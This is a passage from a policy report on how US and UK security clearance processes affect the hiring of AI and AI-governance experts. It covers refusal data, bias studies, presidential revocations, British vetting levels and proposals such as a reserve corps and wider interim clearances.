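After 2015 the published figures became less useful each year. ODNI replaced the agencies' names with numbers for fiscal 2016 and 2017, dropped the section for 2018, and blanked out every value for 2019. It has released no edition since April 2020. Congress has required counts of unfavourable decisions since December 2019, but ODNI has to send them only to committees.

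The counts Congress receives may also be unreliable. Jones notes that GAO found errors or gaps in the data on completed adjudications at six of the seven agencies it checked. Anyone calculating a refusal rate would need those data.

Defence figures are more recent but no easier to interpret. A lawyer writing for ClearanceJobs (2021) found through a freedom-of-information request that the defence department refused or revoked an average of about 5,657 clearances a year from fiscal 2016 to 2019, including those of contractors. For fiscal 2021, DCSA reported 1,810 refusals and revocations in 836,461 cases, or 0.22 percent. That total includes suitability decisions, identity-card checks and alerts about people who were already cleared, so the rate for first-time applicants is probably higher. Neither source explains why the number of refusals and revocations fell by two thirds.

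The most recent figure comes from a March 2026 meeting, where DOHA's director said that 98 percent of decisions were favourable. It too combines first applications with reinvestigations, and the great majority of the people it covers are Pentagon staff and contractors. Applicants to the CIA or NSA should expect a higher risk of refusal, though the old rates are a weak guide to how much higher. At the same meeting, a member of the public asked whether DCSA would start reporting how often it rejects contractors' applicants. The Information Security Oversight Office recorded the question as awaiting an answer.

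### Who is refused?

On the best evidence available, the process mostly keeps out people with money problems. In October 2017 the Defense Security Service, which then oversaw contractors' clearances, told Congress why 486 contractor employees had been refused clearances that year. Jones reports these reasons, and some cases had more than one.

| Reason cited | Cases | Share of the 486 |
|---|---|---|
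| Financial considerations | 378 | 78% |
| Personal conduct | 102 | 21% |
| Drug use | 66 | 14% |
| Criminal conduct | 63 | 13% |
| Foreign influence | 33 | 7% |
| Foreign preference | 23 | 5% |
| Alcohol | 21 | 4% |
| Sexual behaviour | 3 | Under 1% |
| Psychological conditions | 2 | Under 1% |

Foreign ties played a part in at most 12 percent of these refusals, assuming no case involved both foreign guidelines. That seems to count against the idea that the process mainly removes people with international lives, but foreign ties could still be a serious risk for the few people who have them. They may be rare among refusals because most contractor employees have probably never lived abroad, while nearly everyone has bills to pay.

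The list also covers only people who received a decision on an interim clearance between 2014 and 2016. It is nine years old, and judges have since become stricter with applicants who have close family in China.

Many applicants worry more than they should that mental illness will disqualify them. In about 2.4 million actions from 2012 to 2018, the Pentagon's adjudicators refused or revoked 12 clearances on psychological grounds alone. DCSA says none of these decisions was made solely because someone had sought treatment.

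### Why a low refusal rate can hide a high barrier

A refusal rate covers only people who apply and wait for a decision. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers would be useful in cleared government jobs, and 400 of them are not citizens. Of the 600 citizens, 300 never apply, some because they assume that a former flatmate in Beijing disqualifies them. Another 100 apply but take other jobs while they wait. Agencies decide the remaining 200 cases and refuse 4.

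In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, only 196 can start work, even though the refusal rate is 2 percent. The official rate would be the same if all 1,000 had applied and 980 had been cleared.

*An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities in DON's Personnel Security* (Lo, Ciani and colleagues, 2023) gives some indication of how many people leave late in the process. It covers 420,600 people in the Department of the Navy's clearance records whose cases were under adjudication from 2017 to 2019. Of these, 93.5 percent had a favourable outcome and 0.5 percent had a refusal or revocation.

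The other 6.0 percent, about 25,000 people, had outcomes the researchers called neutral. These include cases the adjudicators lost authority over, usually because the person had left the job, withdrawn eligibility, refused interim clearances and pending decisions. About eleven people were in this category for every one formally turned down. If a tenth of them had given up because of the process, it would have kept out about as many people by delay as by refusal. Anyone who quit before adjudication would add to that total.

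DCSA's figures for fiscal 2021 leave a similar gap. It sent about 16,380 preliminary letters warning of a refusal or revocation but only about 1,744 final ones. Some people who received a warning will have answered it successfully, and others may have left or still been waiting, but DCSA does not report how many were in each group.

People who never apply are even harder to count, since they leave no file. The ClearanceJobs survey on marijuana is too doubtful to provide an estimate. The fall in Americans studying in China suggests that some people rule themselves out years before they would apply, though most of it has other causes.

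People also stay away for reasons that have nothing to do with clearances. If pay is why most of the 300 citizens in the example never applied, faster vetting would bring in few of them.

### What the crisis-hiring study found

*Building AI Surge Capacity* is the study that deals most directly with AI experts. Its researchers interviewed people in government, industry, universities and non-profits. They also compared the legal routes an agency can use to hire someone quickly, looking at who is eligible, how long each route takes, who pays and which conflict-of-interest rules apply.

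Even the faster routes typically take three to six months before anyone starts work, and the clearance can take longer. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that a Secret clearance takes several months and a Top Secret clearance with SCI takes six months or more, often closer to a year. The latter estimate is a little longer than the contractor average of 243 days, which leaves out the SCI step.

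The study also found that agencies interpret the same standards differently, such as those on past drug use, so a cleared person who changes agency may wait weeks or months for the new one to accept the clearance. An expert told the researchers that this can happen even when the clearance is at a higher level than the new job needs.

The study says the standards on drug use "may disqualify or discourage" people from places such as Silicon Valley, where it says drug use is more common. The cautious wording is appropriate because the study does not count people who failed on these grounds, and an expert's impression that engineers are discouraged is weaker evidence than a record of engineers who turned down offers.

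Several interviewees described a shortage of AI staff in government, especially people who also know biology or cybersecurity. They blamed the small number of such experts and hiring rules that favour traditional credentials. One participant said the national laboratories were less short of staff. CAISI, which another interviewee considered the government's leading group for assessing AI, had just over 20 people.

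The study has limits as evidence against clearances. Its map of where experts work is a best guess, because companies are reluctant to reveal what expertise they have. It considers only citizens, and it is about emergencies. An eight-month wait would be too long if a model were attacking the power grid this week, but tolerable for someone planning a ten-year career. The evidence shows that clearances would slow down a crisis response, but it cannot show that they deter more people than pay does. The researchers say that explaining why AI experts avoid government was outside their scope.

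### Does vetting treat groups unequally?

For years, nobody could tell how many people the clearance process kept out or who they were. The process does not record an applicant's race, so RAND's *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* (2021) looked at where bias could enter, without measuring whether it did. A revised version in 2022 explained that agencies collect race data in hiring, so someone could measure disparities by linking hiring records to clearance records.

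A later study, RAND's *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce*, examined the SF-86, the adjudicative guidelines and earlier research on human judgement. The researchers also spoke with experts on vetting and on diversity, according to ClearanceJobs' *Report Asks Questions About Bias in the Clearance Process* (2023). The researchers concluded that some questions could disadvantage certain groups even if every official applied them fairly. For example, minority applicants are more likely to have a criminal record or financial problems to report, partly because of racial gaps in wages. Training for investigators and adjudicators covered cognitive bias but not how to deal with applicants from diverse backgrounds.

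In a March 2023 report, Lo and colleagues did much of what RAND's first study had left undone by linking the Navy's personnel records to its clearance records. As far as they knew, they were the first to test for such disparities using data from a federal vetting programme. They found no conclusive differences by race, ethnicity or sex. Adjudicators refused or revoked the clearances of 0.5 percent of Asian and Pacific Islander personnel and 0.5 percent of white personnel. Among sailors and marines, for whom the researchers had more data, birthplace and citizenship at birth made no difference either.

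This result is encouraging and draws on data from hundreds of thousands of people, but it does not settle the question for China specialists. The category "Asia" groups sailors born in Manila with those born in Shanghai. The data include only people who already belonged to the Navy or worked for it, not those whom recruiters had turned away. The researchers did not test whether some groups waited longer, but they recommended further research on this.

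The results are also surprisingly similar across groups. Age and type of employment made almost no difference to the outcomes, although a 19-year-old recruit and a 50-year-old contractor have very different histories to investigate. Other research had found Black and Hispanic sailors more likely than white sailors to face recorded investigations or courts martial, which might be expected to show up in clearance records. The process may really produce such similar outcomes, but errors in matching the two databases could also have hidden real differences.

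Unequal treatment would be easiest to miss if it took the form of delay. ClearanceJobs' *Is There Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* (2022) reported that ODNI was looking into whether polygraph examiners needed training on race and ethnicity, and into the slowest tenth of cases, which its published times left out. If people with relatives abroad are concentrated in that tenth, they could be approved at the same rate as everyone else and still lose more job offers.

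Bloomberg found that in the 2010s judges refused clearances to contractors with ties to China far more often than to those with ties elsewhere. This is hard to compare with the Navy result because Bloomberg counted mostly contested cases, and ties to a country are not the same as ethnicity. Both findings could be accurate if adjudicators approve most people of every background quickly but are much stricter with the few whose close relatives live in China.

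### Clearances revoked by presidential order

Since January 2025, some people have lost clearances without any adjudicator applying the 13 guidelines to them. On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the clearances of dozens of former intelligence officials revoked. They had signed a 2020 letter saying that the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop looked like a Russian operation. In March 2025 he withdrew access to classified information from 15 named people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the lawyer Mark Zaid. A judge later blocked the revocation of Zaid's clearance.

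Two cases were closer to AI and technology. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had run the cybersecurity agency CISA and had said the 2020 election was secure. The same order suspended clearances at organisations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. The company said fewer than ten of its employees held clearances. Those employees came under review because they worked with Krebs rather than for anything in their own files.

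In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials on the president's instructions. She accused them as a group of abusing public trust, for example by politicising intelligence. One was Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist who worked on AI at NSA. The agency had vetted and cleared him itself, and it lost him when it was short of AI experts.

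These revocations differ from adjudication. An adjudicator has to connect a concern to facts about the person, and the applicant can cite mitigating conditions in response. A president can revoke a named person's clearance by order without that process, so someone with no debts, drug use or foreign ties is no better protected than anyone else. Executive Order 12968 forbids discrimination by race, religion, sex, national origin and other characteristics, but does not list political opinion.

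Political vetting can also end a candidacy before anyone asks about a clearance. In July 2025 the Army secretary cancelled the appointment of Jen Easterly, another former head of CISA, to a teaching post at West Point. The appointment had been announced the day before, and a right-wing activist had complained about her record under Biden. Her clearance was not the issue and the job was not in AI policy, but many senior AI policy posts are political appointments, and the White House can reject candidates for these over a past employer, a donation or an old article without giving a reason.

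The people directly affected are so few, compared with the roughly five million who are cleared or eligible for sensitive posts, that adding them all to the official statistics would hardly change the revocation rate. The effect on everyone else is harder to judge. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, Charles Sowell, who represents industry on the government's security committee, complained in March 2026 that companies had received no formal guidance on the orders removing clearances from former intelligence officials who sit on their boards. If companies with security departments were unsure what the orders meant for them, a researcher who has criticised the administration in print could reasonably be unsure too.

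### Does the process favour conventional careers?

Critics argue that clearances select for people who grew up in one country, stayed there and took steady jobs. The rules give this argument some support, because any doubt that remains after the background check counts against the applicant. Someone who has lived on grants in Oxford, Berlin and Singapore is harder to check than someone who has lived at two American addresses and worked for one large employer.

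The Pentagon also treats some problems more flexibly than others. Its adjudicators can grant a conditional clearance when they would otherwise recommend refusal but think they can manage the risk. Jones reports that in 2024 DCSA described this option as covering five guidelines, which did not include foreign influence: sexual behaviour, finances, alcohol, drugs and criminal conduct. An applicant with large debts may therefore get a clearance on condition that they keep repaying them, but there is no equivalent option for an applicant whose mother lives in Shanghai. There is some logic to this, because applicants can pay off their debts but can't change who their relatives are.

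Employers keep out more people when they ask for an active clearance at application, as CAISI does for some posts. The Institute for Law & AI notes that standard hiring filters may also screen out some independent AI researchers because they have only a bachelor's degree, regardless of their foreign contacts.

Pay is the strongest rival explanation for why researchers stay out of these roles. Leading researchers at AI companies can earn seven or eight figures a year, while federal pay stops at six. One of the faster hiring routes had a base-pay cap of about $163,000 in 2025. An engineer who would lose nine tenths of his income and have to sell his shares may reject a government job before he considers the SF-86, the security clearance questionnaire.

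Job security matters as well. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps, and a number of them later resigned or took the Trump administration's offer to leave. Clearances cannot explain these departures, since these people already had the jobs. A federal hiring freeze was in force when the Institute for Law & AI did its research, but it exempted national-security roles, so it probably affected jobs that need no clearance more than jobs that do.

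Pay is a much weaker explanation for people at non-profits, whose salaries are closer to the government's and many of whom chose their work for the public good. If such a researcher is a citizen, has no shares in an AI company and wants a government job, an eight-month wait or a former colleague in Beijing may well decide whether she gets one. Most AI governance researchers are probably more like her than like the engineer. The selection argument is therefore more convincing for them than for AI experts in general, and it is more about which willing candidates get through than how many people are willing.

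NIST could test the effect of clearance requirements better than any outside researcher. Its AI center, CAISI, advertises some technical posts that require a current TS/SCI clearance and others that list no clearance. The employer and the politics are the same, and the pay is probably similar. If the posts without the requirement attract many more qualified applicants, and people with more varied careers, the requirement is keeping many candidates out. If both kinds of post attract few, the main barrier is something else.

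## How does Britain vet people for government AI work?

A foreign national can get a government job testing AI models in London without a security clearance. The employer is the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to its *Director AISI* job notice. CAISI, its American counterpart, had just over 20 people in 2025.

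The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. Candidates for other posts must meet the civil service nationality rules, which admit British people, Commonwealth citizens and many Europeans. CAISI, by contrast, has required US citizenship even for a research post that needed no clearance.

Some of the institute's posts do require vetting, and British vetting depends heavily on how long a person has lived in the country.

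### The four main levels

As in the United States, people cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A sponsor, usually the employer's human resources or security officer, confirms that the role needs one and opens the case. United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), which answers to the Cabinet Office, then carries out most of the checks.

The access and checks in this table come from the government's guide to clearance levels, *National security vetting*. The guide gives no residence periods, so those come mainly from the institute.

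| Level | What it allows | Checks it adds | Usual UK residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Information marked OFFICIAL, the lowest British marking | Identity, right to work, job history, unspent convictions | No fixed period |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Work near public figures at risk, at sensitive sites or with information useful to terrorists | Security questionnaire, employer's records, spent convictions, Security Service (MI5) records | 2 years or more |
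| Security Check (SC) | Regular, unsupervised access to SECRET material | Credit and financial history | 2 years on the careers page; 5 in recent job notices |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material | Full review of finances, long interview, interviews with referees | About 10 years |

The baseline check, which is not a clearance, covers only unspent convictions, meaning those recent or serious enough that people must still declare them to most employers. The Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) is a clearance, but it does not give access to SECRET files.

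SC is roughly equivalent to an American Secret clearance, though it also allows occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET material. DV is closer to Top Secret with SCI, because people need it to read TOP SECRET codeword material, the most tightly held kind.

A department can also request SC clearance for someone who could not make reasonable career progress without it. This gives British employers slightly more freedom to clear people early than American contractors have, because US rules forbid contractors from clearing extra staff in advance.

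The residence periods are somewhat flexible. In its summer job notices, including one for a security engineer, the AI Security Institute normally expects five years in Britain for an SC. In February it asked for only two, and put DV at about five instead of ten. The Welsh Parliament asks candidates about three years' residence for its own vetting, but a shorter stay is "not necessarily a bar", according to its *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020). The test is whether the checks can produce enough information for a decision.

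### Money, drugs and foreign ties

Officials look at applicants' finances more closely at each higher level. The CTC has no credit check. For an SC, UKSV consults a credit reference agency and may ask for a financial questionnaire if something looks wrong. For a DV, officials review all of an applicant's assets, debts, income and spending, including finances shared with a partner. Applicants may have to provide three months of bank and credit card statements, loan agreements and a mortgage statement, according to UKSV's guide for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*.

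Drug use is a standard subject in the DV interview, which usually lasts about three hours and mostly takes place by video. The guide sets no period of abstinence, whereas the FBI has a one-year rule for marijuana. Most SC and CTC applicants have no interview, and their past drug use probably gets less attention unless it led to a police record. The published list of DV checks does not include a polygraph, which the NSA and CIA both require.

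The DV interview also covers family, relationships, foreign travel and "general political views". Officials weigh how serious any conduct was, how often it happened, why it happened, and whether it leaves the person open to pressure. These factors resemble the American whole-person concept, but the guide has no equivalent to SEAD 4's separate lists of foreign-influence concerns and mitigating conditions. A British researcher with a co-author in Beijing therefore has much less guidance for predicting how an official will judge that relationship.

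Time in China can also cause two separate problems for an applicant. A British student who spent three of the past five years in Beijing has Chinese contacts to explain and, even if those contacts raise no concerns, may not have lived in the UK for as long as SC clearance usually requires.

According to the guide for existing clearance holders, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, people with a CTC or above must report a change of nationality, a new partner or an arrest. SC and DV holders must also report a big change in their finances. The list does not include ordinary trips abroad, which cleared Americans must report, but a British employer can set its own travel rules.

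### What the AI Security Institute requires

The institute's notices from 2026 show a wide range of requirements.

| Post | Vetting | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who attacks models' safeguards | Baseline check; strong preference for people eligible for a CTC | Any may apply |
| Scientist who evaluates biological AI models | SC before appointment, then DV | Any may apply, subject to vetting |
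| Strategy and delivery adviser | Baseline check; strong preference for people eligible for a CTC | Civil service list |
| Strategy lead, who advises ministers | SC | Civil service list; no visa sponsorship |
| Director | SC | Civil service list |

The sensitivity of the work seems to matter more than whether it is technical. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* notice requires only the baseline check for staff who look for ways around the safeguards of leading models and share what they find with the developers. The institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* notice requires DV for a post that involves closer work with the security services.

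CAISI requires the person who leads its chemical and biological evaluations to already hold a TS/SCI clearance, which excludes a university biologist who has never done classified work. That biologist could apply for the British institute's biology post because the institute will sponsor newcomers for clearance. They appear able to start on an SC while the longer DV process continues.

On the application form for the biology post, candidates state whether they are citizens of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. These countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, so the question may concern access to shared intelligence, but the notice gives no reason for it. In 2025 the AI Security Institute was more explicit about nationality in *Technical Engagement Lead*, its notice for a post briefing senior officials on advanced AI. It said it could accept only people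 able to meet the DV criteria, which it called "largely restricted to UK nationals".

Some policy posts that deal with national security are open to foreign citizens. The strategy lead advises ministers on national-security risks from AI, and an Indian or Irish citizen with the right to work can apply, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead*. They can also apply for the post of director, who leads the institute's dealings with the national security community.

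The AI Security Institute gives conflicting eligibility rules for some applicants. Its careers page treats indefinite leave to remain, the British equivalent of a green card, as enough for a non-technical post. The nationality list in its *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* job advert accepts that status only for people who were eligible for the post-Brexit settlement scheme for Europeans. A Brazilian with indefinite leave, for example, should ask the recruiter before applying.

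### How long does British vetting take?

The last detailed public figures appear to be four years old. They come from *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. UKSV's targets at the time were to finish 85 percent of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85 percent of DV cases within 95 days. In November 2022, it finished only 36 percent of CTC and SC cases on time, and 54 percent of DV cases, up from 7 percent of DV cases that April.

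Ministers say the service has since improved a great deal. Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in November 2025 that UKSV was meeting all its targets after a programme to stabilise it, according to *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary answers. He did not say how many days vetting took. When another MP asked for the average time at each level, Jarvis again replied that UKSV was meeting its targets (Parallel Parliament, *Vetting*, 2025). He added that officials review the targets regularly, so the 25- and 95-day figures may have changed.

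If those targets still apply, most British applicants wait far less than American contractors, who wait an average of 197 days for Secret and 243 for Top Secret. The figures are not directly comparable, because the British targets are for a share of cases and the American figures are averages. UKSV could meet its DV target even if 15 percent of applicants waited a year or more, and people who have spent long periods abroad may well be among them. The guide for applicants gives no timescale and advises them not to leave their current job until the sponsor confirms both the clearance and a start date.

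### One researcher in two countries

Priya, a hypothetical 34-year-old Indian citizen, tests AI models for biological risks. In one version of her case, she has lived in London since 2014 and has indefinite leave to remain. In the other, she has lived in Washington for the same 12 years and has a green card. She has a clean record in both.

| Work | Priya in London | Priya in Washington |
|---|---|---|
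| Testing models with unclassified information | Yes, at the AI Security Institute | Not at CAISI if the post requires citizenship; possible at a company or charity |
| Advising ministers or officials on AI security | Probably, with an SC | From a think tank, using public information |
| Evaluating biological risks with SECRET information | Probably, with an SC | Only under a rare limited access authorisation |
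| Regular work with TOP SECRET intelligence | Doubtful unless she becomes British | No |

Britain could probably clear Priya to SC. She has more than twice the usual residence, and her Commonwealth citizenship satisfies the nationality rules for the policy posts. She also has the ten years of residence that DV normally requires, but the institute's 2025 notice suggests that she could still be refused DV because of her citizenship. She might start the biology job on an SC and then lose the job if her DV application failed, because the institute makes employment conditional on both.

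The United States could not give her a clearance, because only citizens are eligible. A limited access authorisation would cover at most one programme or contract. Her twelve years in Washington would help investigators check her background but would not make her eligible.

If Priya were Chinese, she could still apply for the London job attacking models' safeguards, which uses the baseline check, but the nationality list would probably exclude her from the strategy post. The public guides don't rule out an SC for a Chinese citizen, but they don't show how often UKSV grants one.

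Britain's residence rule can disadvantage British citizens who have worked abroad. One returning from six years at an AI safety charity in Berkeley may have more trouble getting SC clearance than Priya, because most of their records from the past five years are in California. In the US, SEAD 4 sets no minimum residence for an American returning from London, although the investigation may take longer. Many people in AI governance have moved between Berkeley and London, so the British rule could affect a good number of them. The institute does not publish how many candidates it loses this way.

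### What Britain keeps private

An American contractor can read hundreds of DOHA decisions and see how a judge treated someone with similar family ties or debts. Britain appears to have no comparable public archive, so nobody could produce a British version of Bloomberg's count of refusals among applicants with ties to China.

The law does not require the British government to tell a new recruit why it turned them down on security grounds, although officials are supposed to give reasons where they can. Employees and contractors can appeal within the organisation and then to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel. An applicant without a job offer has no right of appeal, and the guide does not make clear whether someone with only a conditional offer has one.

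Ministers also refuse to release basic numbers. When an MP asked how many cases were waiting at each clearance level, Jarvis declined to say, citing the practice of successive administrations (Parallel Parliament). In August 2026 another MP asked how many people without the necessary clearance the Foreign Office had exempted in 2025, and whether any guidance covered such exemptions. The government replied in September that it "does not comment on security matters" (UK Parliament, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2026). The United States is more open about waiting times and contractors' appeals, but it has stopped publishing refusal rates for its intelligence agencies.

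British vetting may soon change. In April 2026 the prime minister ordered a review, led by the former judge Sir Adrian Fulford, after the controversy over Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington. It covers the whole developed vetting (DV) process, including cases where departments may have overridden the recommendation of UK Security Vetting (UKSV) (Parallel Parliament, *Public Appointments*, 2026). The government plans to publish only a summary (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). In mid-October the chair of Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee was still asking when it would appear (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Mandelson report*, 2026).

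## What would lower the barrier, and at what risk?

A researcher can start preparing for a clearance years before applying, but little official help is available at that stage. Walsh and colleagues tell people who are unsure about the form to ask their employer's security office, which someone two years away from a job offer doesn't have. The table separates steps that have official or RAND support from those that are only common advice.

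| Step | Support | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every question truthfully and completely | SEAD 4 and RAND | None |
| Stop illegal drug use | SEAD 4 and RAND | No set period of abstinence for the clearance itself; some employers set one |
| File tax returns and agree a payment plan for anything owed | SEAD 4 | Works best with a record of payments |
| Ask the security office about doubtful answers | RAND | Only possible once there is an employer |
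| Return the form quickly and reply promptly to the investigator | RAND | Does not shorten the queue |
| Keep a dated list of trips, addresses and foreign contacts | Common advice | Helps with accuracy, not with the contacts themselves |
| Start in a job that needs no clearance | Common advice | The later investigation takes just as long |

A list of contacts saves a lot of work when the form arrives, but it needs to be stored safely. If someone stole a China specialist's list, it could expose people in Beijing who had spoken to her frankly.

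Starting in an unclassified job lets a researcher learn how government works and meet managers who might later sponsor her for a clearance. It would not qualify her for CAISI's cleared posts, which require applicants to already hold a current clearance.

Walsh and colleagues also cover some less obvious mistakes. The government expects applicants to complete the form in their own words, so they should take a confusing question to the security office, not a chatbot. Cannabidiol (CBD) products, which many shops sell for stress, can contain enough of marijuana's active ingredient to cause a failed drug test. Living with a partner who uses marijuana can raise a concern even if the applicant has stopped.

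Applicants who have followed bad advice, such as advice to leave out a foreign friend, should correct the form at once and note who gave the advice and when.

### A reserve corps of cleared experts

None of these steps gets anyone a sponsor, which only the government or a contractor can provide. In its November 2025 study of crisis hiring, the Institute for Law & AI proposed sponsoring outside experts before the government needs them. Its proposed National AI Reserve Corps would recruit people from companies, universities, non-profits and independent research, and start their clearances as soon as it had chosen them. Members would keep their regular jobs until a crisis.

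The proposal could include some governance researchers as well as engineers, because "systems safety and risk governance" is one of the eight kinds of expertise the study lists. Members would train with federal agencies in simulated crises, perhaps twice a year. Former officials told the study's researchers that civilian reserves easily become confused about who is in charge, so the exercises matter as much as the clearances.

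During a crisis, members would become special government employees, a temporary status for people an agency expects to work no more than 130 days a year. Their usual employers could keep paying them, which the law forbids for almost all regular federal staff. The study also proposes giving them job protection like that of military reservists.

A new Top Secret clearance costs an agency more than $5,000, so clearing 500 experts would cost more than $2.5 million. Pay, training and a permanent office would probably cost much more. The study recommends that Congress create the corps, because only Congress can allow higher pay. But the executive branch could start one sooner under existing hiring powers.

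It is unclear who should run the programme. The study considers the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NIST. Homeland Security has the most experience with emergencies, but several researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less likely to join one it sponsored. They cited its bureaucracy and objected to some of its work.

Conflict-of-interest law is a more serious problem. Special government employees face somewhat lighter rules, but criminal law still bars them from working on matters that affect their own finances or their employer's. If an OpenAI model caused the crisis, OpenAI's engineers would probably understand it best, but they would need a waiver to work on the response as reservists.

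Another objection to a reserve is that it would clear hundreds of people who may never need access, while the need-to-know rule exists to limit how many people can see secrets. An agency could reduce this security risk by giving members classified material only during exercises and emergencies. But it could not leave them inactive for too long, since a contractor's employee, for example, needs a new clearance after more than 24 months without access.

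The study's cheaper alternative is a "zero-hour" contract, under which an expert is cleared in advance, stays on call and bills only for hours worked. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already signs contracts for goods and services before disasters happen. Contractors' staff are generally exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees, so this route might suit people with shares in AI companies. The agency would presumably have to show that the contract created a real need for access to classified information, because contractors may not have staff cleared just to keep them in reserve.

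### What has become of the Strategic Reserve?

The government has since adopted a version of the idea. In NSPM-11, the White House gave OPM until early October 2026 to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. OPM could meet that deadline without enrolling anyone. The memorandum sets no rules on clearances. Within days of its release, Small Wars Journal (2026) named clearance timelines among the practical problems.

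By early December the reserve had not publicly opened. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) reports that OPM briefly put a draft recruitment site online at scout.gov on 1 December. A spokesperson said staff had published it by mistake. The draft invited private-sector technology workers to advise the Pentagon in emergencies while keeping their jobs. They would probably be special government employees and would not advise on matters involving their own employers.

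Applicants would have to be US citizens with security clearances. Wolfram's article, a short summary of a Washington Sun report, is unclear about whether they must already hold a clearance or could get one after being chosen.

If members need a clearance to apply, the reserve will draw mainly on former officials, contractors' staff and the few cleared people at AI companies. If OPM or the Pentagon sponsors members for clearances, an outside researcher could get a first clearance without taking a full-time government job. Either way, members would presumably be cleared before an emergency, as the institute proposed.

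The draft is also narrower than the institute's plan. It was aimed at private-sector technology workers, so it is unclear whether a policy researcher at a charity could join. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists called outside advisers a "band aid" for a government that has lost much of its own technical staff.

### Tech Force and Horizon's fellowship

Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025, brings technologists into federal agencies for one or two years. It aims to hire about 1,000 people a year, most of them early in their careers. OPM says the participating departments include Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. About 30 companies support the programme, and some of their staff can join and later return to their old jobs.

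Tech Force speeds up hiring much more than vetting. Agencies can use a special authority to skip the slow ranking of applicants, but fellows go through the normal clearance process, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said agencies had promised to handle these cases as efficiently as possible. That may help, since officials have sometimes cleared political appointees within weeks or even days. But if 1,000 fellows move to the front of the queue, other applicants may wait longer.

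By June 2026, there were plenty of candidates for federal technology jobs. In a memo to agency heads, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) counted 1,829 qualified people available, including candidates from Tech Force and a federal cybersecurity scholarship. He did not say how many of the jobs required a clearance, so the number cannot show whether vetting was holding people back.

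Creating a pool of approved candidates does not ensure that they get hired. In the last ten years of the Presidential Management Fellowship, an older programme, on average half the finalists never got a federal post. The institute suggests that a fee of $8,000 per hire put agencies off and that long hiring times drove candidates away.

Tech Force is an imperfect route for AI governance researchers. Its listed projects are mostly about modernising government software, not evaluating advanced models or writing policy. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* describes a branch, War Force, that recruits software engineers for the Pentagon. Company staff who join Tech Force must take unpaid leave or resign, and ethics officials may still have to review their shareholdings case by case. In Nextgov's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit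 temporary workers* (2025), a former acting OPM director said his first question was what rules would guard against conflicts of interest.

In June 2026, Horizon launched the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which fits governance researchers better. It places experienced technical and policy people, on what Horizon calls an accelerated timeline, in federal offices that work on AI security.

It is unclear how Horizon plans to deal with clearance delays. It can quickly find candidates and match them with offices, but it cannot speed up background investigations. A fellow who already has a clearance, or who joins an office with plenty of unclassified work, could be useful within weeks, while one who needs SCI access for their main task could wait most of a year.

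### Wider use of interim clearances

Interim clearances are the quickest way to shorten that wait, because agencies can already grant them. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that interim access can save several months, but that some agencies rarely use it and others restrict it so heavily that the holder can do little. In its article on Tech Force, the institute suggests that agencies may overestimate the risk that someone with interim access will later be refused a full clearance. It wants senior officials to back the staff who grant interim access, who may otherwise fear being blamed if a case goes wrong.

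Interim access could save a lot of time. Suppose 100 fellows need Top Secret clearances and would each wait the contractor average of 243 days. If they all got interim access after 24 days, they would together gain about 60 years of cleared work. At the overall refusal rate of about 2 percent, agencies would later refuse clearances to about two of the 100, who would already have had months of access.

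Those two would probably have money problems and no link to a foreign government. But an average refusal rate is a poor measure of the danger, because one spy can do more harm than 60 years of extra work can offset. The case for interim access is strongest when an office can start someone on a few Secret files, and much weaker when the job requires access to a large intelligence database on the first day.

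Wider use would probably do little for applicants with close foreign contacts, so agencies could cut the average wait without helping the China specialists they are short of.

### Reciprocity and drug rules

Better reciprocity would help people who already have a clearance and save investigators from repeating old work. The main drawbacks are that agencies would need compatible records and the receiving agency would lose some control. An agency that handles especially sensitive material has a fair reason to check a newcomer again, particularly if the first agency granted the clearance despite a known concern. One expert told the Institute for Law & AI that contractors' staff can have even more trouble than civil servants transferring a clearance.

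The study proposes coordinated drug-use guidelines across agencies, including shorter look-back periods (how far back past use counts against an applicant). It also suggests more waivers for people with critical skills who pose little risk. Some agencies already make such exceptions, apparently without consistent standards.

If every agency used the same one-year rule, Leo, the hypothetical evaluator who once took psilocybin, would not have to wait until 2034 to apply to the FBI. The FBI could shorten its own hiring rule without waiting for Congress, but no agency can waive the legal ban on clearing current drug users.

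Agencies that enforce drug laws can reasonably object to a uniform rule on past drug use, because an agent's history could embarrass the agency or weaken the agent's testimony. That objection hardly applies to someone who tests AI models. Waivers for scarce experts are harder to defend, since they would excuse an engineer for drug use that would disqualify a clerk. Requiring a shorter period of abstinence for everyone would be fairer and easier to explain to applicants.

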